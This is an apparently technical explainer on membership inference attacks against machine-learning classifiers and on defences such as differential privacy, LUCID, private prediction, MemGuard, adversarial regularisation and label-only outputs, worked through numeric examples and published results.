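A score below 1 proves that the record was not in the training data, and a score of exactly 1 is almost conclusive evidence that it was. A score above 1 reveals nothing about membership, even to a strong adversary who knows every other training record, because the classifier would be identical with or without the record.

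| Test, with 1,000 training records | Members caught | Non-members wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 1 | 100% | 21% |
| Score above 1.23 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Score of exactly 1 | 79% | Almost none |

An attacker who ranks records by score gets an AUC of 0.81, which looks like a serious leak. But to lower the false positive rate to 0.1%, this attacker has to raise the threshold to 1.23, where members are no more common than non-members. An attacker with the same scores who looks for values of exactly 1 identifies most members with almost no false positives, so the first attacker is using the wrong statistic. A threshold on boundary distance would fail in the same way, because distance puts these records in the same order as the score.

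LiRA can avoid the mistake because it also estimates how members' scores are distributed. The version that needs less compute uses only "out" models and can't avoid it, because for many records a score of 1 is not unusually high.

### Support vector machines

Support vector machines are maximum-margin classifiers, and their support vectors are the training records with non-zero weights. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* gives the decision score of its SVC classifier as

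Σ yᵢαᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b,

where the sum runs over the support vectors and K measures how similar two records are. In the linear version, K is the dot product. The default is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 when a record is compared with itself. For two unrelated records with many independent features of equal mean and variance, the default γ makes it about 0.14. A support vector's own term therefore stands out in its score here too.

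To compute this sum, the model has to store the support vectors, which are training records. As *Truth Serum* (2022) points out, anyone who holds the model can read these records. In its tests, a linear support vector machine stored 121 support vectors on average. An attacker who can only query the model must identify the support vectors from their scores.

Unlike the classifier in the example, SVC allows training records to score below 1, with a penalty set by a parameter C, which is also the maximum weight a record can have. Records with a weight strictly between zero and C score exactly 1, and those with a weight of C score 1 or less. The cluster of members at exactly 1 remains, but a low C moves some members below it, so a score under 1 no longer proves non-membership. In the example with 100 records, the weights are about 0.00005 and the default C is 1, so the limit has no effect.

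In practice the attacker must accept scores slightly different from 1, because scikit-learn's solver stops by default when its answer is accurate to about 0.001. In the example with 1,000 records, accepting any score within 0.001 of 1 would wrongly flag about 0.6% of non-members. That is still far better than ranking by score, but the attacker would need a tighter tolerance to reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

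Members with a weight of zero are safe from such a test, but an attacker who can tamper with the training data can give some of them non-zero weights. In *Truth Serum*, adding records with flipped labels raised the number of genuine training records stored as support vectors from 121 to 512.

*Truth Serum* also shows how planting one record can reveal whether another was in the training data. Suppose the target would lie on the boundary of a model trained without it, and every other record is at least δ from the target. The attacker plants a record with the opposite label δ/2 from the target. If the target is in the training data, the boundary has to pass between the two records, only δ/4 from each. Otherwise, the nearest training record is at least δ/2 from the boundary.

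For neural networks, *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights αᵢ as evidence instead of the scores. The attacker has the network's parameters and a pool of candidate records. It computes the gradient of each candidate's lead over the closest competing class, then looks for the combination of gradients that best reproduces the parameters. Candidates with large coefficients are probably members. In theory, members beyond the margin have coefficients of zero, so this attack also misses them.

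In the linear example with 1,000 records, this attack would find the same 79% of members as the test for a score of exactly 1. It is more useful with deep networks because it requires no shadow models or knowledge of how the developer trained the network. Golbari and colleagues report that it beat existing attacks on three image datasets when the attacker had only the parameters and a pool containing the training set. An attacker who receives only scores can't use it because it needs the parameters.

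### How SVC turns scores into probabilities

A support vector machine has no natural probabilities, so SVC adds them by a method called Platt scaling:

1. Split the training records into five parts. Train on four parts, score the fifth, and repeat until every record has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
2. Fit the formula p = 1 / (1 + exp(Az + B)) to these held-out scores z and their true classes.
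3. Train a final model on all the records. For each query, put its score into the formula.

The held-out scores in step 1 don't directly reveal membership, because each comes from a model that didn't train on the record. But scikit-learn's documentation confirms that the final model, which trained on all the records, answers the queries. With two classes, its probabilities rank records in the same order as its scores, so a threshold attack works equally well on either unless rounding gives different scores the same probability.

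In the linear example with 100 records, the held-out scores average about 0.44, because each of the five models trains on 80 records. Platt's method targets a probability slightly below 1 at such scores (51/52 for a class with 50 records), which makes A about −9. A typical non-member then gets a probability of about 0.989, and a member gets 0.9999. Even after rounding to two decimals, every member shows 1.00, but only about one in ten non-members does. Because the formula is fitted to records the models haven't seen, it doesn't saturate as the sigmoid of 100 times the score did, and the attacker gets a clearer signal.

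These figures are approximate, and scikit-learn warns that the method produces meaningless probabilities on very small datasets. Unless the constant B is zero, a probability of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a score of zero, so some records near the boundary get a label that contradicts their probability. An attacker who wants the score is better off calling `decision_function`, if the provider exposes it.

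To replace the built-in option, scikit-learn recommends its calibration tool with `ensemble=False`, which works the same way. With `ensemble=True`, the tool averages the probabilities of several models, each trained on part of the data. If the data is split into five parts, every member is in the training data of four of the five models, so averaging weakens the membership signal but doesn't remove it.

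### A real case of confidences near 1

In *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that predict whether C or C++ code has a security flaw. They trained three kinds of neural network and attacked each with a classifier that had learned from one shadow model. The highest probability in the model's output was close to 1 for most samples, whether or not the model had trained on them.

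The table gives the range of AUC over the three networks and two designs of attack classifier.

| What the attack classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.48–0.52 |
| Logits | 0.48–0.51 |
| Loss | 0.47–0.78 |
| Logits and loss | 0.99–1.00 |

The top row looks like the saturated model in the linear example, but the logit attack did no better than guessing. If saturation were the main problem, the logits should have separated members from non-members. Confidences near 1 may hide a difference in the scores, but they don't prove there is one. The logit attack also lacked the true label, so it couldn't tell a confident correct answer from a confident wrong one. A likelihood ratio attack with many shadow models might have found more.

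The near-perfect results in the bottom row are poor evidence that logits and loss together expose such models, at least until someone explains the loss values behind them. The loss is computed from the logits and the true label, so it can add only the label to the information in the logits. The loss values are also implausible. For one network, Liao and colleagues report a median loss of 5.85 for members and 5.98 for non-members. A loss of about 6 means that the model gave the true class a probability of only about 0.25%, which can't be typical of a model that labels most code correctly with a confidence near 1.

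## What difference does it make that a model is deterministic?

Calling a model deterministic can mean three things. First, its training can be deterministic, so that the same records always produce the same model. Neural networks usually start from random weights and go through the records in random order, but the computer generates these choices from a number called the seed. Anyone who repeats the training with the same seed, software and hardware should get the same model. Second, the trained model can be deterministic, so that the same query always gets the same answer, as with ordinary classifiers. Third, if a provider adds noise to the answers as a defence, that noise can be deterministic. For example, the provider may store each noisy answer and return it whenever the query recurs.

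### The strong adversary's test

A strong adversary, who knows the training algorithm and all the other training records, can settle membership with a simple test if training is deterministic and the adversary also knows the seed:

1. Train one model with the record and one without it.
2. Find a query that the two models answer differently.
3. Send that query to the real model and see which of the two answers comes back.

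Suppose a clinic's model labels a patient ill if a blood measurement is above a cut-off halfway between the average for healthy training patients and the average for ill ones. The decision score is the measurement minus the cut-off. The adversary knows that the training data includes healthy patients with measurements of 1, 2 and 3 and ill patients with 6, 7 and 8, and wants to know whether it also includes an ill patient with 11. Without that patient, the averages are 2 and 7, so the cut-off is 4.5. Adding the patient raises the average for ill patients to 8 and the cut-off to 5.

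| Query | Score, record included | Score, record left out | Label, record included | Label, record left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (the record itself) | 6.0 | 6.5 | Ill | Ill |
| 9 (far from the boundary) | 4.0 | 4.5 | Ill | Ill |
| 4.8 (near the boundary) | −0.2 | 0.3 | Healthy | Ill |

The score reveals membership whatever input the adversary queries. The label reveals it only for inputs between 4.5 and 5, where removing the record flips the prediction. The adversary has both trained models on their own computer, so they can find that range and need only one label query within it. Labels protect the record from this adversary only if both models give the same label for every input the provider accepts.

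Almost any change to the training data moves the parameters slightly, so full-precision scores usually differ. An exception is the earlier maximum-margin example, where removing a record that scores above 1 doesn't change the model. Very small differences can also be unreliable, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time and change the last digits.

An adversary who doesn't know the seed has to train many models with the record and many without it, then compare the two distributions of answers. The test then gives a probability instead of a certainty, unless the record changes the answer by more than the seed does.

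### Why differential privacy needs randomness

Differential privacy puts a limit on this test. A procedure M that turns a dataset into an output is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means the two datasets produce each output about equally often. A common variant adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

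The clinic's label for a query of 4.8 fails this condition. The model returns "healthy" with probability 1 if the record is in the data and with probability 0 if it isn't, so the inequality would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0. No ε satisfies that, and adding δ to the right side helps only if δ is 1, in which case every model meets the condition.

The same argument rules out every deterministic output that depends on the data. If the output differs between two datasets, then turning one into the other by changing one record at a time must change the output at some step. The datasets just before and after that step violate the inequality.

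The randomness that differential privacy requires can enter anywhere between the training records and the model's answer. If a developer adds enough noise during training, the finished model can answer every query deterministically and still satisfy differential privacy, by the data processing inequality.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, work out what the guarantee means for a strong adversary who must say which of two candidate records completed the training set. The adversary's advantage is at most

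(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

If δ is negligible, this gives 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.46 for ε = 1, or accuracies of 52.5% and 73%. The limit is tighter for attacks with a low false positive rate, because the true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false positive rate plus δ. With ε = 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% identifies at most 0.27% of members.

### Attackers who don't know the other records

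A model can fail the definition of differential privacy without exposing anyone to an ordinary attacker. Suppose such an attacker sends the clinic a query of 9, receives a score of 4.0 and works out that the cut-off is 5. The data could include the patient with 11, but ill patients with 7, 8 and 9 would give the same cut-off. Because the attacker doesn't know who the other patients are, their records act as noise, even though nothing in the system is random. The attacker can only compare how often a cut-off of 5 would arise depending on whether the patient with 11 is included.

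Humphries and colleagues argue that the strong adversary is often unrealistic for this reason. They also object that the strong adversary's game trains a different model depending on the coin flip. A real owner trains only once, as in Yeom and colleagues' game.

The ordinary attacker's uncertainty about the other records does not guarantee privacy, however. In the first maximum-margin example, an attacker who knew none of the other records could still identify members almost perfectly from their scores. Members may also share something that non-members lack, such as having attended the same hospital. Humphries and colleagues found that standard attacks work better in that case, and that differential privacy no longer limits them in the same way, because it bounds the influence of one record and not of many related ones.

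### Adding noise only where one record matters

For most queries to a well-trained classifier, as for the 9 in the example, no single training record can change the label. In *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers via iDP Verification*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) built LUCID, which adds noise only to the other labels. LUCID needs all the training records, so the provider runs it. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen fix the random seed and treat training as deterministic, so the label for any input depends only on the dataset.

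LUCID measures confidence as the gap between the two highest decision scores. For each class, it computes the highest confidence at which removing one training record could change the label of some possible input. Above that bound, LUCID returns the model's label unchanged. In the clinic, removing each of the seven patients in turn gives cut-offs between 4.5 and 5.33. The bound is therefore 0.5 for "healthy" and 0.33 for "ill", and LUCID would add noise when a query falls between 4.5 and 5.33.

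For a neural network, the bound takes much more work:

1. Train the network on all the records, then train it again once for each record with that record left out. The datasets in the tests had between 2,800 and 36,000 training records.
2. Merge the retrained networks into a "hyper-network", in which each weight is an interval wide enough to cover its value in all of them.
3. Use an optimisation program to find the highest confidence at which the original network chooses a class and some network within the intervals does not. The result may be too high, because the intervals also cover networks that nobody trained.
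4. Split the group of networks with the highest bound into clusters of similar ones, and compute a bound for each cluster. Repeat until the highest remaining bound belongs to a single network.

The provider can stop the computation early, because a bound that is too high only causes unnecessary noise. The computation took 4.8 hours on average on a 128-core server. After that, LUCID answers a query in 0.16 milliseconds. Running a query through all the retrained networks identifies the sensitive labels exactly but takes 25 seconds.

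At or below the bound, LUCID picks a label at random, with a weight of e^(ε/2) for the model's own label and 1 for every other label. With two classes, it returns the model's label 62% of the time when ε = 1 and 50% of the time when ε = 0.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on 11 small networks for tasks such as detecting spam accounts and predicting credit card defaults. LUCID lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points at ε = 0 and 1.1 points at ε = 1. They report an average drop of 12.7 points for differentially private training.

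That average is a poor guide to how much performance private training has to sacrifice. It combines two methods, ALIBI and DP-SGD. ALIBI lost only 2.7 points at ε = 1, but it comes from research on label differential privacy, which aims to hide the labels of training records rather than their presence. DP-SGD, which adds noise at every training step, lost 14.2 points at ε = 0.2 and 14.3 at ε = 1, although ε = 1 needs much less noise. Something other than the noise, perhaps the choice of training settings, was probably limiting its performance. On three of the networks, DP-SGD did about as well as guessing.

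### Why LUCID's guarantee is weaker

LUCID aims for *individual* differential privacy, which Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues proposed in *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) as an alternative that preserves more utility. Ordinary differential privacy compares every pair of neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. The individual version compares only the actual dataset with its neighbours. Soria-Comas and colleagues argue that this gives each person in the data the protection differential privacy was meant to provide, though it doesn't protect groups. *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases via Individual Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that the two datasets in the definition are no longer interchangeable, since one must be the actual dataset.

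The weakness is that the amount of noise now depends on the data. In the clinic example, LUCID would add noise to its answers for queries between 4.5 and 5.33 if the patient with 11 is in the data, but only between 4.25 and 4.75 if not. A strong adversary can work out both ranges and send a query of 5.2. The answer is always "ill" if the patient is not in the data. At ε = 0, its strictest setting, LUCID answers "healthy" half the time if the patient is in the data, so a single "healthy" answer proves membership.

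The proof of LUCID's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes the decision to add noise is the same for both datasets. The bound also covers only the removal of records. An adversary may therefore still be able to rule out a non-member by finding a noise-free label that would have been different if that person's record had been in the data.

Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, turned the same weakness into a practical attack on individual differential privacy. For example, they ask whether more than 50 people in a dataset have some property. The answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Changing one record can alter the answer only if the true count is 50 or 51, so the system adds noise only then. A visibly noisy answer therefore narrows the count to two values, which reveals more than the exact answer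 would have. A smaller ε makes the noise larger and so easier to notice. With enough such questions, they could reconstruct an entire dataset at any stated ε above zero, and they needed far fewer questions to test one person's membership. The attack still worked when every answer contained some noise.

Their attack uses numerical answers, where noise is easier to recognise than in a label. They didn't test it on LUCID. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measured accuracy and running time but ran no membership attacks, so nobody has shown how much LUCID leaks in practice.

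LUCID's guarantee also applies to each query separately. Under individual differential privacy the losses add up, so 100 noisy answers at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 100, which is effectively no protection. At ε = 0 the formal total stays at zero, but the position of the noise can still reveal a member, as in the clinic example.

### Private prediction

Private prediction also trains an ordinary model and randomises its answers, but it satisfies full differential privacy. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version for two classes, labelled 0 and 1. The provider adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to the predicted label and returns 1 if the result is above 0.5. At ε = 1, this reverses 30% of labels, however confident the model is.

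A provider can add less noise to confident predictions without repeating LUCID's mistake if it lowers the noise gradually, so that neighbouring datasets always get similar amounts. Wicker and colleagues' method computes a range for each parameter that covers every value training could have produced if up to k records had been added or removed. It then checks whether all models within those ranges give the query the same label. The larger the k for which they do, the less noise the provider needs.

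*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) restates the formulas. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, they imply that the provider reverses about 39% of labels if one record could change the prediction, 7% if it would take 50 records, and practically none if it would take 100. The 39% rate close to the boundary is worse than the simple version's 30%, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also reports that the method can't improve on worst-case noise along the boundary. The method helps a lot farther away. On retinal scans, Wicker and colleagues kept accuracy high at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the simple version allowed.

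Private prediction has usually reduced accuracy more than private training has, and Ghitu and Wicker attribute this to worst-case noise. They have since applied the same kind of analysis to training, and their method was more accurate than DP-SGD with matching settings when ε was small.

Answering more queries privately also takes more training data. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) requires the full list of answers to satisfy differential privacy, not just each answer. The basic method splits the training data into separate blocks, trains a model on each and returns a noisy majority vote. Each record is in only one block, so it can change only one vote. With standard accounting, the amount of data needed grows with the square root of the number of queries.

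Yan's improvement relies on an existing technique that uses almost none of the privacy budget except on near-ties. After each near-tie, the algorithm picks a label at random and from then on uses only models that agree with it. This leaves fewer ways for the models to disagree, so near-ties soon stop occurring. If an adversary fixes all the queries in advance, the data needed grows roughly as the 3.5th power of the logarithm of the number of queries. Going from a million queries to a trillion then multiplies the requirement by about 11 instead of 1,000. Yan proves a similar result for adversaries who adapt their queries to earlier answers, but only for linear classifiers. The amount of data these theorems require also rises steeply with the complexity of the model.

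### When repeating a query removes the noise

An attacker can average out noise if it is drawn independently for each answer. Suppose a provider returns the model's own label 62% of the time, as LUCID does near the boundary at ε = 1, and draws again for every query. If the attacker sends the same query 100 times, the most common answer will be the model's own label about 99% of the time.

| Where the randomness enters | Answer to a repeated query | Can the attacker average it away? |
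|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The same | There is no noise to remove |
| Fresh noise on every answer | Varies | Yes |
| Noise on each answer, stored for reuse | The same | Only by using similar inputs |
| Noise during training | The same | No |

LUCID stores each noisy label and returns it again if the query is repeated. The attacker can get around this with 100 slightly different inputs from the same side of the boundary, each of which gets its own noisy label. When LUCID's memory is full, it overwrites the oldest label, on the assumption that the attacker has forgotten it too. An attacker with more memory could repeat that query and combine the old and new labels.

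Differential privacy accounts for averaging by counting every answer toward the total privacy loss. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total of 10. The advanced composition theorem, which Yan also uses, gives about 5.3 but requires an extra δ of 0.00001. A provider who wants a lower total has to limit the number of queries or add more noise to each answer.

Adding the noise before the first query prevents later queries from causing more privacy loss. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) presents PrivTab, which condenses a table of labelled records into a short summary with noise added and classifies new rows from that summary alone. Every answer therefore depends on the same draw of noise. Alrawajfeh and colleagues ran a likelihood ratio attack on PrivTab and on two similar models without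 privacy protection, using medical records of pregnant women. For the most vulnerable record, the attack was right almost 100% of the time on the unprotected models, but its accuracy was much closer to 50% on PrivTab. If the provider made a new summary of the same records, however, the attacker would have a second draw to average with the first, and the provider would have to count the additional privacy loss.

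## Does rounding, distorting or hiding scores protect the training records?

A provider can make a model's outputs less detailed without retraining the model or making its predicted labels less accurate. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) argue in *MemGuard* that preserving accuracy matters in finance and healthcare, where losing even 1% may be intolerable. Hiding scores also removes the easiest signal, because an attacker who sees only labels can't query a record once and compare its score with a threshold.

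Choquette-Choo and colleagues use the term *confidence masking* for defences that alter or hide the confidence scores but have little or no effect on the predicted labels. Some providers round the probabilities or return only the highest ones. More elaborate methods distort the probabilities to mislead an attacker.

### Early tests of rounding, top-k and label-only outputs

Shokri and colleagues tested simple forms of these defences in 2016. They trained neural networks on retail purchases and Texas hospital stays, with 100 classes each, and ran their learned attack on several versions of the output. For comparison, they also tried L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training and so makes it harder for the model to fit individual records closely.

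| Defence | Attack accuracy, purchases | Test accuracy, purchases | Attack accuracy, hospital | Test accuracy, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 66% | 83% | 55% |
| Top three probabilities | 92% | 66% | 83% | 55% |
| Rounding to three decimals | 92% | 66% | 83% | 55% |
| Top probability only | 89% | 66% | 82% | 55% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 89% | 66% | 81% | 55% |
| Softmax temperature of 20 | 84% | 66% | 76% | 55% |
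| Label only | 66% | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Moderate L2 penalty | 77% | 72% | 66% | 56% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 53% | 63% | 52% | 35% |

Even rounding to one decimal, or returning a single probability, cost the attacker only one to three percentage points.

A temperature of 20 lowered attack accuracy by seven or eight points. But an attacker who knows the temperature can undo the change by raising each probability to the 20th power and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so the drop shows only that this attack worked poorly on the new format.

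Returning only the label was much more effective against an attacker who queried each record only once. That attacker's accuracy fell to 66% and 73%, about what the gap attack would achieve if both models labelled all their training records correctly. But the later attack with noisy copies was right 87.4% of the time on a similar purchase model, so most of the apparent protection disappeared.

On the hospital data, the moderate L2 penalty weakened the attack more than hiding the scores did, and it slightly improved the model's test accuracy. The strong penalty brought the attack close to guessing, but it lowered test accuracy by three points on the purchase data and 20 points on the hospital data.

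### MemGuard

Jia and colleagues' defence, MemGuard, treats the attacker's classifier as something to fool. It works in three steps:

1. The provider trains its own membership classifier, which guesses from a probability vector whether the record is a member.
2. For each query, the provider looks for a small change to the vector that moves this classifier's guess close to 50:50. The new vector must still sum to 1 and have the same top class.
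3. The provider returns the changed vector with a certain probability and the original vector otherwise. It chooses this probability to keep the average distortion within a budget.

MemGuard measures distortion by adding up the absolute changes in the scores. For example, changing (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) gives a distortion of 0.38 + 0.29 + 0.09 = 0.76. With a budget of 0.38, the provider could return the changed vector at most half the time.

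The provider doesn't know which classifier the attacker will use, but inputs that fool one classifier tend to fool others too, and MemGuard relies on this. In Jia and colleagues' tests on three datasets, attacks became less accurate as the distortion budget grew. For the same average distortion, MemGuard reduced attack accuracy more than regularisation or differentially private training did.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues then tested the strongest possible version of this defense, which could change the probabilities in any way that preserved the label. On the Texas hospital data, the accuracy of an attack on the probability vector fell from 84.0% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. The gap attack stayed at 73.9%, and the label-only attack with noisy copies stayed at 80.3%. On the purchase, location and census data, the accuracy of the attack on probabilities also fell to 50.0%, while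 the label-only attacks were as accurate as before.

The distorted vector still leaks membership, even though the attack on probabilities scored only 50.0%. It shows which class has the highest probability, so an attacker could ignore the rest of the vector and be right 73.9% of the time with the gap attack. The attack on probabilities did worse because it was trained on shadow models without MemGuard and so relied on the high confidence that MemGuard hides. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing attacks on the scores with the gap attack. If they do significantly worse, the defence is probably masking the signal rather than removing it.

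MemGuard would better protect a model with a small accuracy gap, such as the earlier linear example with 100 training records, where an attacker with one query learns almost nothing from the top class.

The distortion also has a drawback that test accuracy doesn't measure. MemGuard preserves the most probable class, but some users apply their own cut-off to the probabilities, like the insurer in the earlier example who acts at about 2%. A distorted probability can fall on the wrong side of that cut-off, and rounding to one decimal place would turn 2% into zero.

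In *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020) object that MemGuard doesn't make members and non-members less distinguishable in general. They instead pass every probability vector through a second network, the purifier, trained to reconstruct vectors from non-members. This makes members' vectors look more like those of non-members. They report that the purifier lowers attack accuracy by up to 15% and classification accuracy by less than 0.4%, and that it produces predictions 4,636 times faster than MemGuard.

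Choquette-Choo and colleagues expect the purifier to fail against label-only attacks too, even though it may change a few labels. They didn't test this, but they reason that the model and the purifier together are just another deterministic classifier, whose boundary should lie about as far from each record as before.

### Adversarial regularisation

A provider can also make scores less revealing during training. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, train a classifier f together with a membership attacker h. The attacker receives a record, its true label and the classifier's probability vector, and estimates the probability that the record is a member. The classifier minimises

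average training loss + λ × (the best attacker's gain),

where λ sets the weight given to privacy. The gain is

½ × average of log h over members + ½ × average of log(1 − h) over non-members,

so it is high when the attacker gives members a high probability of membership and non-members a low one.

Training alternates between the attacker and the classifier. The attacker trains for several steps on batches of members and non-members, then the classifier takes one step to lower both its own loss and the attacker's gain.

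Nasr and colleagues trained a classifier against a membership attack. On the purchase data, this reduced attack accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6% and test accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On the hospital data, it reduced attack accuracy from 63% to 51% and test accuracy by 4.4 points. They conclude that an adversary can't design a better attack than the one the classifier has already trained against.

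That conclusion is too broad. The attacker in the training game sees only the model's answer to one query, the record itself. The game doesn't include an attacker who also queries altered copies of the record, so the training objective doesn't directly penalize revealing answers to those queries. Training may also fail to find the best attacker, even among those who send one query.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model with this defence and adjusted it until an attack on the probability vector was within three percentage points of guessing. Label-only attacks still did much better, because the gap between training and test accuracy had shrunk only slightly, but they could no longer beat the gap attack by more than three points. Stronger settings also stopped label-only attacks, but test accuracy was lower than with other defences that protected equally well.

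Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, report that their method greatly reduces the accuracy gap. The disagreement may come from different data and settings. Either way, an attack that uses only the scores can't show whether the method reduces overfitting or mainly hides it.

### Restricted outputs in two studies from 2026

In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) tested restricted outputs on models that had undergone machine unlearning. Unlearning removes the influence of particular training records, for example because a user has asked for their data to be deleted. The attacker queries the model before and after the removal and decides whether a record was removed, was kept or was never in the training data, which random guessing would get right one time in three.

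The target was a small network trained on CINIC-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The table shows how often the attack was right.

| What the attacker receives from both models | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full probability vector | 77.2% |
| Label | 69.2% |
| Top three probabilities | 68.7% |
| Top probability | 67.6% |
| Rounded probabilities | 65.7% |

The attack did 3.5 percentage points better with labels than with rounded probabilities. Sampling error is about one percentage point on a test set of 2,700 records, so it probably doesn't explain that gap, though it could explain the small difference between labels and the top three probabilities.

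The data processing inequality limits only the best possible attack, and Fu and colleagues' classifier may not have learned well from the extra numbers in a rounded vector. In another of their experiments, the attack usually did better with just the true class's probability than with the full vector, even though the full vector includes it. Ties created by rounding may also have hidden some of the top labels.

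Unless the top scores are tied, an attacker who receives a rounded vector can read the label from it and run the label attack instead. A provider therefore shouldn't choose rounding just because 65.7% is lower than 69.2%.

Another test in the same paper used the same dataset and type of network, but its label-only attack was right only 62.5% of the time. It recorded only whether each label was correct, as the gap attack does. The original model labelled 100% of its training records and 55.6% of new records correctly. Suppose the retrained model does the same. An attacker can then use three rules:

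- If both labels are correct, say that the provider kept the record. This is right for every kept record.
- If only the first label is correct, say that the provider removed the record. This is right for about 44% of removed records.
- If the first label is wrong, say that the record was never in the training data. This is right for about 44% of those records.

The average is (100 + 44 + 44) / 3, or about 63%, which is close to the reported result. The attack with 69.2% accuracy probably used more information, such as which wrong class the model chose. Two label-only tests can differ in accuracy by almost seven points because of how the attacker uses the same output.

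*From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the case where a provider trains several models on one dataset. The researchers used photographs of faces to train separate models to predict age, gender and race. The attacker saw each model's predictions but not its scores. It sent each model the original photograph and 30 noisy copies, then measured how often the prediction was correct and how often it changed. For age, it sorted the predictions into ten-year groups.

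| Models queried | AUC without scores |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.565 |
| Race | 0.602 |
| Age | 0.694 |
| All three | 0.775 |

An attacker can combine the answers of all the models that trained on the same photographs. A provider that tested only the gender model might therefore wrongly conclude that hard labels prevent almost all membership leakage. By the data processing inequality, access to another model can't weaken the best attack, since the attacker can ignore that model's answers.

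A joint attack that used scores had an AUC of 0.960 on models trained on the same face dataset. Those models were less accurate at predicting age, gender and race than the ones in the label-only test, so the difference between 0.960 and the label-only AUC of 0.775 doesn't precisely measure the effect of hiding scores. AUC also doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify while making few false accusations.

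### Changing what the model learns

Regularisation and differentially private training change the model itself, so they can affect its scores, its labels and its answers to altered copies of a record. DP-SGD limits how far any one record can move the parameters at each training step, and it also adds noise.

Fu and colleagues compared these methods with label-only output on CINIC-10. They also tried dropout, at a rate of 95% in the fully connected layers. In the table, the three-way attack is their unlearning attack, and the gap attack column is derived from each original model's training and test accuracy.

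| Defence | Three-way attack (guessing: 33.3%) | Gap attack (guessing: 50%) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 72.2% | 55.6% |
| Label only | 62.5% | 72.2% | 55.6% |
| Dropout | 58.4% | 66.6% | 54.9% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 5 | 35.1% | 51.1% | 46.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 34.9% | 50.8% | 40.1% |

Hiding the scores does not change the gap attack's accuracy. Dropout weakens both attacks and lowers test accuracy by less than one point, except on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy fell almost five points, from 68.0% to 63.2%. Dropout also reduced the three-way attack's accuracy there from 62.9% to 43.9%, while label-only output reduced it to 53.3%. Fu and colleagues consider dropout the best compromise.

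Private training nearly stops both attacks, but it lowers test accuracy on CINIC-10 by 9 points at ε = 5 and by 16 points at ε = 2. The attack results hardly differed between the two settings, but ε = 2 provides a stronger guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared a wider range of defences on models trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. With most forms of regularisation, even the gap attack was still right at least 60% of the time. Only strong L2 regularisation and private training consistently reduced membership inference, and both made the models much less accurate. These two also protected outliers, the unusual records that a model is most likely to memorise. When the private models were about as accurate as undefended ones, ε was above 100, which makes the formal privacy guarantee almost meaningless.

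The best results came from combining private training with transfer learning. The model first learned general features from CIFAR-100 images whose membership did not need protection, then used the private records only to learn the final task. This reduced leakage with little loss of accuracy. The method requires suitable public data, which may not exist for hospital records.

The effect of L2 regularisation on test accuracy varies a lot between experiments. In Shokri and colleagues' test on purchases, the strong penalty reduced attack accuracy to 53% and left test accuracy at 63%. Nasr and colleagues, also testing on purchases, report that an L2 penalty strong enough to reduce attack accuracy to about 52% left test accuracy at only 32.1%, compared with 76.5% for adversarial regularisation. A provider can't assume that either result applies to its own model.

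Tests of private training can also overstate the protection it gives. Huang and colleagues trained their face models with DP-SGD, which lowered the AUC of the joint attack on scores from 0.879 to 0.550 and accuracy on race from 76.6% to 72.0%. But ε was about 635, so the training gave effectively no formal guarantee. With more noise, ε fell to 22.7, the AUC to 0.519 and accuracy on race to 67.0%.

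However, the attacker's shadow models were trained without this noise, so the attack had learned from undefended models, as in the tests of MemGuard. This favours the defence, although Huang and colleagues call the test conservative because the attacker can't copy the private training. An attacker who trained shadow models with DP-SGD might do better, so the AUC of 0.550 at ε = 635 is weak evidence that so little noise is enough.

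### Do query limits make hidden scores safer?

Even though labels leak membership, defenders can argue that hiding scores is still worthwhile. Hiding them forces an attacker to send more queries or do more preparation, and a provider can limit each customer's queries.

It is reasonable to argue that query limits hinder boundary attacks. If an attack takes 2,500 queries per record and the limit is 100 a day, an attacker with one account would need 25 days to test one person. Choquette-Choo and colleagues reply that an attacker can open many accounts. At 25 cents per person, testing 10,000 people costs $2,500, which might deter a curious individual but probably not an insurer.

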